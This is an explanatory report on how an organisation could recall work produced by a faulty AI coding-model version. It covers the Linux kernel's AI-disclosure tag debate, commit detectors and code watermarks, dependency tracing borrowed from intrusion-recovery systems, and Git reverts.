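Under the same policy, an agent must never add the Signed-off-by trailer, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The person submitting the patch has to review the generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. (A patch is a proposed change, which kernel developers send to each other by email.)

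The argument began in the summer of 2025. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that the developer Sasha Levin had used a language model to write a kernel patch, to the surprise of even the maintainer who had accepted it. Jakub Kicinski objected to recording the model because the information had no proven use and people could look it up later through a link to the original email. Another participant wanted to know "who or *what* to blame" for a bug, especially if there was a pattern. Levin (2025) agreed with Kicinski. He argued that the author was to blame, and that the project had long debugged problems with tools without tracking their versions. He also wanted to avoid giving contributors the excuse that the AI did it.

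Torvalds (2025), the creator of Linux, wanted the rules to treat AI like any other tool. He wanted contributors to say when they had used a tool on a patch and explain how they had used it. The policy with the Assisted-by trailer entered the kernel in February 2026 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*).

On July 1, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner complained that the kernel's history had started to serve as free advertising for AI companies, and asked what anyone would do with that much detail. Most people other than the core contributors didn't disclose their AI use anyway.

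Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the original discussions gave two reasons for recording the model. Developers could find the commits that might be tainted if a court ruling went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose.

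Hardly anyone else defended recording the model version. Brown (2026) remembered that it was meant to help reviewers judge patches, but suspected that the differences came from the skill of the people using the tools. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public, and that the harness was becoming relevant too, since people can run the same harness with different models. This is a fair criticism of the label, and Anthropic's spring faults support it, but it is a reason to record more. Carvalho Chehab saw no more point in tagging a language model than a compiler or a search engine, and suggested that the kernel's review bot could learn to recognize AI-written patches.

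The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement, because compliance was inconsistent, the trailer was free advertising, and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed. He wanted the trailer as a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review, and didn't care what name was on it. Some people like to show off their model, while some companies forbid their staff to reveal it. Pinchart (2026) pointed out that contributors would still be asked to disclose their tools under another kernel document, which covers generated content in general. Pinchart also used the information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but needed it only when the patch arrived, and in any readable form.

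The people who wanted to keep a tag mostly wanted it for review, before a patch is merged. Someone carrying out a recall needs the information afterwards, when it may be the only clue left. "Assisted-by: LLM" is enough to warn a reviewer, but it can't serve either of the purposes Corbet remembered, because it would give the work of every company's models the same label.

Someone in the thread asked whether the tag covered only code that a model had written, or also patches that a person wrote after using a model to explore the design or find the bug. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the uses, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would help a recall a little by separating generated code from code that a model only helped to plan.

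On July 22, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's shorter version again and asked for a consensus. By then at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by trailers from patches before accepting them, so the information was lost even though contributors had followed the rule. Several developers endorsed the change, and the development version of the kernel documentation then specified only "Assisted-by: LLM".

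About 30 leading developers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on October 8, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle up to that point, 1,884 had the tag, or about 10%, up from the roughly 5% Corbet had counted at the start of the previous cycle. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. He was estimating contributors rather than patches, so comparing his figure with the 10% doesn't give a rate of compliance. But if models had helped with even half of the patches, only about a fifth of those would have had the tag.

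Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed, and worried that the tag would scare people away from useful tools. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would be a handy way to decide whom to spend time helping.

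Levin, who had doubted the value of such labels from the start, sent the patch to remove the requirement the next day. When Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations, Torvalds sarcastically proposed banning compilers as well, and repeated that contributors simply have to understand what they submit. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal. As of October 16, several prominent maintainers backed the patch, but it was not yet part of the kernel. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered the removal certain because the key maintainers had already decided.

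As of mid-October, the tag was being phased out, contributors remained fully responsible for their code, and the general rules on generated content still applied. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the suggested place to explain this is the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether they came from AI-generated code.

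That is somewhat overstated, because the emails are in public archives and, as Kicinski had argued, a commit can link to them. But anyone carrying out a recall would have to follow the link from every commit and read a free-form description that might not mention the version, since no rule would now require it.

Unlike the kernel project, a company can choose its own harness and have it record the model automatically, so it doesn't depend on thousands of outside contributors remembering a rule or making an embarrassing admission. It can also keep its records private, which avoids the concerns about advertising and unreleased model names. The kernel's experience is a good reason not to rely on labels that people add by hand. It is weaker evidence against keeping the information at all, because the developers dropped the detailed label within months, before any faulty model had shown whether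 it was useful.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs, but they will probably not help the shop. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organization using it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

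"High-risk" covers a list of uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding on credit and running safety components of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks applicants for the online shop's vacancies would normally fall under the rule, but the agent that wrote the payment fix would not, because writing code for a shop is not on the list.

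The rule also does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

A company that follows the rule may still be unable to answer the recall query. The Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and even that list doesn't include the model version. A log can satisfy the Act by showing when the system ran and what went wrong, without recording which version wrote each document or line of code. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the faults that Anthropic found in 2025 and 2026, but not for a flaw discovered a year later.

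European data protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and full session logs contain a lot of personal data. The recall query uses only the time, the session number, the harness and model versions, the settings, and the files or systems the agent changed. A company could store those fields for years and delete the conversations much sooner.

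## Inferring authorship when no record was kept

The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, judging that an AI had probably written it. The contributor admitted using AI only for autocompletion, and the commits had no agent's signature. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the dispute, conclude that the available evidence isn't enough to settle whether an AI wrote the code. The shop would face the same question about every unlabeled commit in its fault window.

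### How a commit detector works

A detector is a program that scores each commit by how much it resembles agents' work. To build and test several detectors, Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They identified the commits of five agents (Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) by account names or trailers, filtered out ordinary bots, and counted the remaining commits as human. They then masked the agents' signatures by deleting lines with attributions, links to the tools or vendors' templates, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder.

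One detector measures 32 features of a commit, such as the message's length and layout, the file types, the proportion of added lines, and the code's naming and indentation. It combines them with XGBoost, a method that learns many small decision trees from labeled examples. Another detector uses a word-weighting scheme called TF-IDF to learn which words in the message and code suggest an agent. The researchers trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so a detector couldn't do well just by learning one project's habits.

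A detector's ROC AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The word-based detector reached 0.859 and the tree-based detector 0.792. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, with 16 labeled examples in its prompt, did about as well as the tree-based detector.

Most of the signal comes from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. The word-based detector reached 0.859 on messages alone, but only 0.716 on code alone. A detector that used just three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached 0.789, almost the same as the one with 32 features. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same repository,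 language and month, the tree-based detector's AUC fell to 0.543, which is close to guessing. Relying on the message is a problem for a recall, because a squash that deletes the trailer can delete the long message too.

### Why most flagged commits are human

Anyone using the scores has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags a commit. In the full test, agents had written 5.9% of the commits. The word-based detector flagged 49.7% of these. Agents had written 33.2% of all the commits it flagged, which was the highest precision of any detector in that test.

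Applied to 100,000 commits, those rates give roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 2,930 | 2,970 | 5,900 |
| Human commits | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| Total | 8,830 | 91,170 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits. But human commits outnumber agent commits 16 to 1, so the detector makes two wrong flags for every correct one. If agents had written 40% of the commits and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 84%. Precision measured at one company is therefore a poor guide to precision at another where agents write a different share of the commits.

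The true precision may be somewhat higher than 33%, because agents probably wrote some of the "human" commits without signing them, though the study can't show how many.

A recall is harder still, because reviewers must find the work of one particular version. Suppose the faulty version wrote a tenth of the agents' commits, or 590 of the 100,000. If the detector found them at its usual rate, about 290 would be among the 8,830 flagged commits. A reviewer would have to read about 30 flagged commits to find each one from the faulty version.

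### New agents and later months

Detectors do worse on agents that were not in their training data. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every repository in which it appeared. When they left out Claude Code, the tree-based detector's AUC was 0.702 and the word-based detector's was 0.524. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, the tree-based detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The three smaller agents were easier to recognize, but the study had few of their commits.

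Detector performance also changes over time. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. One possible cause is that the share of Copilot messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, then recovered. For Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.733 to 0.631 between July 2025 and August 2026, but reached 0.801 after the researchers also trained it on newer commits.

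Human commit messages have also become longer since language models came into use, which makes them look more like agents' messages. An organization that uses a detector in a recall should therefore train it on its own labeled commits from around the fault window.

### Looking only at the code

Code on its own can give a more precise result, at least in favorable conditions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, adapted a small language model in two ways, once to AI-written files and once to human-written ones. For each token, their detector compares the probabilities that the two versions assign:

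sₜ = log p_AI(xₜ) − log p_human(xₜ)

A positive score means the token is more typical of AI-written files. The detector combines these scores over lines, blocks and whole files. With a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written files, it found an average of 48.4% of the files that contained AI-written code across six kinds of test. If 5.9% of a company's files contained such code, about 75% of the files flagged at those rates would contain it.

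The researchers call their numbers an upper bound, because they generated the AI-written code with only a few models and prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. But the detector did much worse when a model had filled gaps in a human-written file, which is closer to what agents do in an established repository. It found only 19.1% of the AI-involved files in an outside benchmark of code that people and AI had written together.

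Reviewers also can't rely on the detector to pick which lines to check, since it wrongly flagged about 17% of human-written lines. Deleting comments cut the share found by a simpler version of the detector from 47.1% to 21.4%.

### Naming the agent behind a pull request

Results on pull requests look much better. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier to name which of five agents had written each of 33,580 pull requests. It reached an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share found.)

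That average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex opened 64.9% of them. Always answering "Codex" would therefore be correct about two-thirds of the time. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, and it was never tested on human authors because the data contained none.

Some of the classifier's clues also came from signatures. A trailer turns a one-line commit message into one of several lines, and the classifier counted that as a difference in style. A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed trailers, links, templates and tool names before measuring anything. The proportion of Copilot's commit messages with several lines then fell from 55% to 2%. With text alone, the new classifier still reached an F1 of 0.947 across the five agents, but only 0.446 for Claude Code.

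AgenTag can also recognize that a pull request comes from an agent it hasn't seen. It places pull requests by the same agent close together in an abstract space and treats any pull request far from every known group as unfamiliar. When Ghaleb left out each agent in turn, this method separated known from unknown agents with an average AUC of 0.837. Ten labeled pull requests were enough to add the missing agent, though the F1 score averaged equally over all five agents was then only 0.674.

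These tasks are easier than sorting commits. A pull request has a title, a description and often several commit messages, so there is more text to judge. Choosing among five agents also avoids the problem of a large human majority. Ghaleb also tested AgenTag on telling agents from people, and it reached an F1 of 0.89, but on pull requests split evenly between the two groups. If its errors fell equally on both groups, its precision would drop to about 34% where agents had opened 5.9% of the pull requests, hardly better than the commit detector.

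### From product to model version

A recall needs the model version, which a classifier that names the product doesn't provide. *Skill Roulette* (2026), for example, ran Claude Code with an OpenAI model and Codex with an Anthropic model. A harness update can also change an agent's behavior, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines this across 35 harness releases with one fixed model. Ghaleb found that 97% of Copilot's pull requests opened with an "Initial plan" commit. This pattern seems to come from the product and might well continue after a change of model.

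Some researchers have tried to identify the model from the code. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports reliable attribution among four well-known models in four programming languages. Telling those models apart is much easier than telling a faulty release from its predecessor. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark with code from 77 models, warns that good results in controlled tests give limited insight into performance elsewhere. Its attribution task requires identifying only the model's family.

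Watching an agent at work gives better evidence. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, give an agent three pairs of small coding tasks that test whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the specification. Their program then compares its actions with earlier runs by known models in the same harness. The program identified the right model from a set of 24, including several neighboring releases, between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the harness.

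When the test also included models without reference runs, the method's balanced accuracy was about 80%, with known and unknown models given equal weight. The shop could use this method to check which model a service is running now, but not to find out which model wrote a finished commit, because Git doesn't store the sequence of actions that led to the commit.

### Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider deliberately puts into a model's output. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, explain a common method. Before the model chooses each token, the software divides the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. The marked text then contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts them. If each list holds half the vocabulary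 and G of N tokens are green, the test score is

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a z-score of 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 times. Short code gives much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues used three sets of programming problems whose human-written solutions average only 57 tokens. A solution of that length with the same proportion of green tokens scores 2.3, and about one unmarked snippet in 85 would score as high.

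Code is also hard to mark, because often only one token is right. In one example, the correct word after "return" was "sum", but "sum" was on the red list, so the model wrote "mean", which was on the green list, and the code failed. An unmarked model solved 33.4% of one set of problems at the first attempt, and a mark strong enough for an AUC of 0.9 cut this to 25.3%. Lee and colleagues therefore marked only the tokens the model was uncertain about. The model then solved 32.6%, and the detector found 83.5% of the marked solutions with fewer than 5% false alarms. On a harder set, marking cut the share of problems solved from 26.3% to 23.7%, and the detector found only 38.4% of the marked solutions.

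Newer marks of this kind can still be hard to detect. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) tested one called STONE on short programs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected 42.8% of the marked programs before any editing and 39.5% after renaming eight variables.

Choi and colleagues' own method marks code after the model has written it. It encodes a short model identifier in choices that don't affect what the program does, such as the style of variable names or whether to write "a < b" or "b > a". Changing spacing or comments doesn't affect the mark, but renaming eight variables can. After this renaming, the researchers recovered the identifier from 97.6% of medium-length files with strong error correction, but from only 1.6% of the shortest files with weaker correction.

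Other watermarks differ in how well they survive editing. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting comments greatly weakens earlier watermarks. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) bases its watermark on the code's meaning to help it survive renaming. After renaming every identifier, the researchers still read 82–84% of the watermark's bits correctly, whereas guessing would get about half right.

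A rewrite by another model does the most damage to an identifier embedded in code. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor marked files, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. The identifier survived in none of the files that GPT-4.1 rewrote and in at most 1.6% for three other strong models. The figure was 32.8% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which often left parts of the code alone.

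The researchers also prove that no mark of this type can survive a rewrite that depends only on what the program does. Real models also have the original wording as input, so better marks may be possible. *RoCoMark* (2026) attributes the failure of existing methods to training that didn't include realistic rewrites by language models. For now, an agent that tidies up code it didn't write could accidentally erase the mark.

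The same problem affects prompts. In *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026), one program rewrote a marked prompt template as a whole, which removed the mark from all 12 copies. Another program edited the template piece by piece, and the mark was still detectable in 21 of 24 rounds.

Choi and colleagues want watermarks to identify which model release produced vulnerable code, as a recall requires, but they say no deployed watermark can do this. Even if one could, the provider would have to add it before anyone knew of the fault. Their proposal also keeps the key secret, so the shop would have to submit its code to a detection service.

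### Ordering a review queue

The most practical use of a detector on unlabeled work is to decide what to read first. The shop would start with the fault window and search for code that resends charges. It could then rank the remaining unlabeled commits by detector score and move payment code up the list, because mistakes there cost more.

In Horikawa and colleagues' test, agents wrote 31.6% of the top-scoring 1% of commits. Out of 100,000 commits, the 1,000 highest-scoring would include about 316 by agents, compared with 59 in a random 1,000. But those 316 would be only about 5% of all the agents' commits. With the word-based detector, reading about 9% of the commits would cover half of the agents' commits.

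An agent's commit may score low if the change is small and the message is short, so the shop would have to check a sample of low-scoring commits as well to estimate how much faulty work remains. A high score doesn't prove that a developer used an agent. In Xu and colleagues' test, the false-alarm rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate.

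## Finding later work that relied on the faulty work

The shop can use records, a detector or both to list what the faulty version wrote. The list leaves out derived work, such as the delivery code with the three retries, because people or other model versions wrote it. Engineers therefore have to start from the list and trace the later work that relied on it.

### The tracing procedure

1. Begin with every artifact known to come from the faulty version, and note when the version wrote it.
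2. Find whatever used one of these artifacts after that time: work that copied it, programs that call it, packages that a server built from it, and anything that a person or agent wrote after reading it.
3. Add these artifacts to the set, and note when each one used the earlier work.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new members until a round adds nothing or a stopping rule closes every remaining lead.

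In symbols, if Sₖ is the set after k rounds,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x : x used some y in Sₖ after y became suspect}

The times matter because payment code copied into another file on September 3 can't contain a mistake the agent made on September 4. The procedure always ends, since the company has a limited number of artifacts, but it may end with most of them in the set.

An artifact in the set could have inherited the fault, but often it hasn't. To keep the set manageable, engineers can stop tracing from an artifact if they check it and find it sound, or if someone completely rewrote it before anyone else used it.

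Sometimes the first clue is a symptom, such as a customer's complaint about receiving two identical parcels. The engineers then have to trace backwards from the parcels to the program that ordered them, and then to the code and the session that produced it. From there, they can trace forwards to whatever else was affected.

### One helper function, four rounds

Suppose the faulty version wrote a helper function on September 5 that sends a request to another company's server. The helper waits five seconds for a reply and makes up to four attempts, without checking whether an earlier one went through. Developers copied it into the shop's order, delivery and refund services, and a colleague described it in the operations manual. On September 20, after the model rollback, an agent running the good version read the manual and then set a 20-second time limit in the configuration of the gateway,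 the server that passes customers' requests to the services.

| Round | Added to the set | Connection | Where an engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The helper | The faulty version wrote it | The provenance record |
| 1 | Copies in three services | Developers pasted the code | A text search, unless they changed it a lot |
| 1 | The manual page | Its author described the helper | A search for the function's name |
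| 2 | Three built programs | The build server made them from the copies | The build logs |
| 2 | The gateway's time limit | The agent read the manual first | The log of the agent's session |
| 3 | Duplicate orders, parcels and refunds | The programs sent requests twice | The shop's databases |
| 4 | Nothing | | |

The gateway's time limit is the easiest item to miss, because a sound model version wrote it after the fault window had closed, and the configuration file contains the number 20 but none of the helper's code. The limit may be harmless, but someone has to check it because it depends on a waiting time that the repair will probably change.

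Reviewers can also remove items from the set. If the developer who copied the helper into the refund service added a check for earlier requests, a reviewer can clear that copy. The reviewer can then remove the refund program and its refunds from the set too, unless something else connects them to the fault.

### What intrusion recovery systems logged and recovered

Security researchers automated this procedure years ago for a related problem. After a break-in, an administrator wants to undo everything the attacker did but keep the work other people have done since. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes that work along with the attacker's changes.

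*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, which logs the requests that programs make to the operating system. If a program writes to a file and another program later reads it, the second depends on the first. Taser traces backwards from a suspicious file to possible sources, and the administrator picks the real ones. Taser then traces forwards from those sources and marks everything that depends on them. It restores the marked files from a snapshot and replays the legitimate changes.

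In one test, an intruder stored 500 illegal pictures on a server and hid them with an altered version of the command that lists files. Undoing the attack required 507 changes. Restoring a snapshot from just before the attack would also have discarded 633 legitimate changes if done after a day, and 4,154 if done after a week. Across all six test scenarios, Taser wrongly undid at most 11 legitimate changes and missed at most two of the attacker's, but only after the researchers had tuned its rules by hand.

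*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, which goes further and reruns the affected legitimate programs. Retro first cancels the attacker's action and restores the files that the action changed. It then reruns later programs whose inputs are now different and checks whether their outputs have changed in turn. If a rerun gives the same result, Retro stops following that path. It repaired ten test attacks, including Taser's six, with no legitimate work lost and no damage missed. Six repairs needed no human help, two needed the user to confirm that a login had been the attacker's, and two needed the user to redo some steps manually.

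Warp applies the same idea to websites, and its starting point is closest to a recall. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes how the administrator supplies a corrected program without having to know who exploited the flaw. Warp reruns past requests with the corrected code, and any request whose result changes may have been an attack. It repaired all six test attacks on a wiki with 100 users. In a typical case it reran 14 of 1,011 page visits, and with 5,000 users it reran 14 of 50,011.

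If the shop had recorded September's requests and the replies from outside companies, it could similarly replay them on a test system with a corrected helper to find the customers who received two parcels.

| System | What it records | Storage per day | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taser | Operations on processes, files and network connections | About 2 GB for a photo website; 8–11 GB under heavy load | Up to 7.4% on a busy web server |
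| Retro | The same kinds of operation with their inputs and results, plus file snapshots | 4 GB for a conference website; 100–150 GB in extreme cases | 35–127% |
| Warp | Web requests, database queries and events in users' browsers | 2–3.2 GB | 24–27% fewer pages served |

These systems can only repair what their logs still cover. Kim and colleagues estimate that a 2-terabyte disk would let the conference website recover from attacks up to about a year old. Warp can't undo the disclosure of private data, though it can help identify the people affected.

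Tracing also has to cover dependencies between machines, since a company's agents rarely stay on one computer. In *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extended Retro to clusters of servers, but only as an early prototype.

### How a broad rule marks nearly everything

In the test with the illegal pictures, the attacker had added an account to the server's password file. Every later login read that file, so Taser marked every later login session and everything people did in it. The researchers removed most of the false alarms by putting the password files on a white list of files that don't pass the mark on. But the attacker later logged in again with the new account and added two more pictures, and two of the three rule sets missed these in the check after a week.

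A long-running program can cause the same problem. In another test, an intruder uploaded pictures to a photo website, and undoing this required 39 changes. Taser wrongly undid 11 legitimate changes when it treated each connection to the web server as separate work. That number rose to 701 after a week when it treated each server process as a single activity for as long as the process ran.

Retro avoids many of these errors by checking whether the part of a file that a program used has changed. A login program reads the whole password file but needs only one person's entry. If the attacker didn't touch that entry, Retro leaves the session alone. After an attack that changed one password, this check reduced the repair from 430 processes and 274 files to one process and four files.

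No rule can narrow the repair if the damage is widespread. In two of Warp's tests, the patch affected every page visit, so Warp reran them all. The reruns took 27 to 29 minutes, compared with less than three minutes for the original work.

A made-up example shows how fast the set can grow in a recall. If three later pieces of work use each marked artifact, and one in five inherits the fault, the set has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 members after five rounds. The expected number of faulty members is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁵, or about 2.4. If reviewers clear sound artifacts after each round, before anyone follows the connections from them, they read only about seven.

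Goel and colleagues found it helpful to run several rule sets and compare the results. The changes that every rule set marked were most likely the attacker's, and the researchers could quickly check the rest by hand. An organization could likewise run one search for copies and calls and another for everything that anyone read, then start its review with the results that appear in both.

### When reading is a dependency

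An ordinary program's code determines how it uses a file, but an agent can use anything in its context, and what it writes may not show that it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how untrusted content spreads through agents, separates explicit from implicit spread. Spread is explicit if pieces of the source reappear in the result, even in altered form, as when the manual's four attempts of five seconds become a 20-second limit. It is implicit if the source only influences a decision. For example, an agent might read in the manual that the system retries automatically and decide not to set up an alarm for failed requests. A text search would miss this influence because there is no alarm to find.

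Explicit spread alone is common. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) examined 24,957 saved edits from Claude Code sessions for words or symbols that had first appeared in something the agent read or ran. In 31.4% of the edits, these came from reading existing files, and in another 11.6% from running code. The total of 43% is a lower bound on the share of edits that drew on material the agent encountered during the session, because the method can't detect an edit that responds to a file without repeating any of its words. The figures cover all kinds of material, so they don't show how often a faulty file leads to a faulty edit.

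To trace such connections, an organization needs a log of what entered each session's context, because Git stores only the output files. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, records which files the agent read and wrote in each action, with a fingerprint of their contents, and warns the user when a result depends on an outdated file. It can't directly track which files a shell command uses, so it compares the working folder before and after each command. This comparison shows which files changed but misses any that the command only read.

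Session logs also have to be complete. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found that 42% lasted more than 24 hours. A tool that replayed only 2 MiB of each transcript would miss 48.1% of the recorded data. In 16 of the sessions, the transcripts contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. If a company deletes the transcripts early and keeps only a short record, that record should list the files each session read, with their fingerprints.

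Even with a perfect log, over-broad marking remains a problem. The cautious rule is to mark an agent's output if anything in its context was suspect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. An instruction file causes the same problem as the server's password file, because one faulty line makes every later session suspect. One remedy is to work out which parts of the context influenced a response and generate it again from those parts alone.

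Another remedy is to look for independent support. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method for agents that have acted on a bad memory. The method builds a graph from memories to actions, traces everything that might depend on the bad memory, and keeps the steps that other trusted information also supports. It replays only the affected steps that matter for the final answer. The gateway's limit could stay, for example, if the agent had also taken the 20-second figure from the card processor's documentation.

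An agent's output can vary from run to run, so a different result on replay doesn't prove that the faulty page affected the original session. Comparing the inputs is more reliable, and a session can be left as it is if the correction didn't change anything the agent read.

People who read a faulty page leave even less evidence than agents do. An engineer who learned the retry pattern from the manual in September may still use it in November, and no session log will show the connection. The shop can search for the pattern and ask the teams who work with the helper about it.

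### Tracing actions back to their reasons

In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues make traceability a formal requirement, meaning that every action should link back to the stored records that justified it. If a record later turns out to be bad, people can use the links to get a limited list of decisions and outside effects to repair. The agent has to save these links when it acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

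They found few systems that could use such links. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offer any way to roll back a decision that stored information had affected, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. The count overstates what is available for the harder cases because it combines three abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, undoing a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The survey doesn't cover all the literature, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low number probably doesn't result from overlooking the subject.

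Correcting a stored fact also tends to leave material derived from it unchanged. If an agent has already summarized a faulty note or turned it into a reusable procedure, deleting the note doesn't remove the summary or the procedure. Some newer systems address part of this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists one called REVISE, which recomputes only the work that a change has invalidated. But REVISE, too, works only if someone has recorded the dependencies beforehand.

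### Code that people have reworked

Tracing gets harder when people have edited the agent's work, which they often do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between February and April 2025, just after the tool's release. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 45.1% of the merged ones were revised first. Of the revised pull requests, 47.7% needed bug fixes, 29.0% needed documentation changes and 27.1% needed code restructuring.

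The 45.1% figure measures rework during review. It doesn't show how much agent code people change after merging, although later papers sometimes cite it for that. The same developers also revised 41.5% of the merged pull requests they wrote without an agent, so such rework isn't unique to agents. The tools have changed a lot since early 2025, so the current rate may be quite different.

The label on a pull request doesn't show who made the revisions. Horikawa and colleagues cite one study in which people guided the agent or enforced project conventions more often than they edited its code directly, so the agent may have made some of the revisions itself. They cite another study in which people made most of the later changes to files that agents had generated.

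Some of the starting set will already be sound because a reviewer fixed the fault before the merge. Removing the faulty version's lines can also remove good work that someone added on top of them. After an attacker deleted records from a database and other users added new ones, Taser could restore the database to its state before the deletion but couldn't keep the later additions. In a similar test, Retro kept them by restoring the file and running the users' update script again. The shop has no script that would repeat a developer's edits to the payment code, so someone will have to separate the good changes from the faulty ones by hand.

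## Reverting, reviewing or rewriting the code

The shop now has a list of the code the faulty version wrote and the later code that relied on it. It can return the whole repository to a date before the fault, revert only the affected commits, review every commit on the list and keep the sound ones, or rewrite the code.

Going back to an earlier date is quick and requires no record of who wrote what. But like restoring a snapshot after a break-in, it discards all the sound work people and agents have done since. The shop also has to know when the fault began, or it may not go back far enough. The other three options keep the unaffected work but depend on the list.

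### How a revert works

A revert is a new commit that reverses an earlier one, which stays in the history. The Git manual distinguishes reverting from resetting or restoring files, which can discard uncommitted work. By default, the revert's message includes the earlier commit's hash, and the manual strongly recommends adding the reason.

To work out the opposite, Git compares three versions of each file: the one just before the old commit, the one just after it, and the current one. In simplified form, the agent's payment fix looked like this, where a minus marks a removed line and a plus marks a new one:

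```
payments/charge.py
-    return processor.send(card, amount)
+    return send_with_retry(card, amount)

payments/retry.py  (new file)
+def send_with_retry(card, amount):
+    ...
```

Suppose two colleagues then built on the fix. One changed the agent's line in charge.py to `return log(send_with_retry(card, amount))` to log each result. The other used the new function in the refund code.

An engineer who reverts the agent's commit runs into both changes. The agent's line in charge.py has since been replaced, and Git can't determine whether the logging should stay, so it marks a conflict and the engineer has to write the correct line by hand. Nobody has edited retry.py since the commit, so Git deletes it without a conflict and without checking whether other files use it. The refund code still calls the missing function, so it fails when someone builds the program or, in some programming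 languages, only when a customer asks for a refund. This is more dangerous than the conflict because Git doesn't warn the engineer.

Even a revert that breaks nothing brings back the old bugs. The agent made its change because payments failed whenever the card processor was slow, and after the revert they would fail again.

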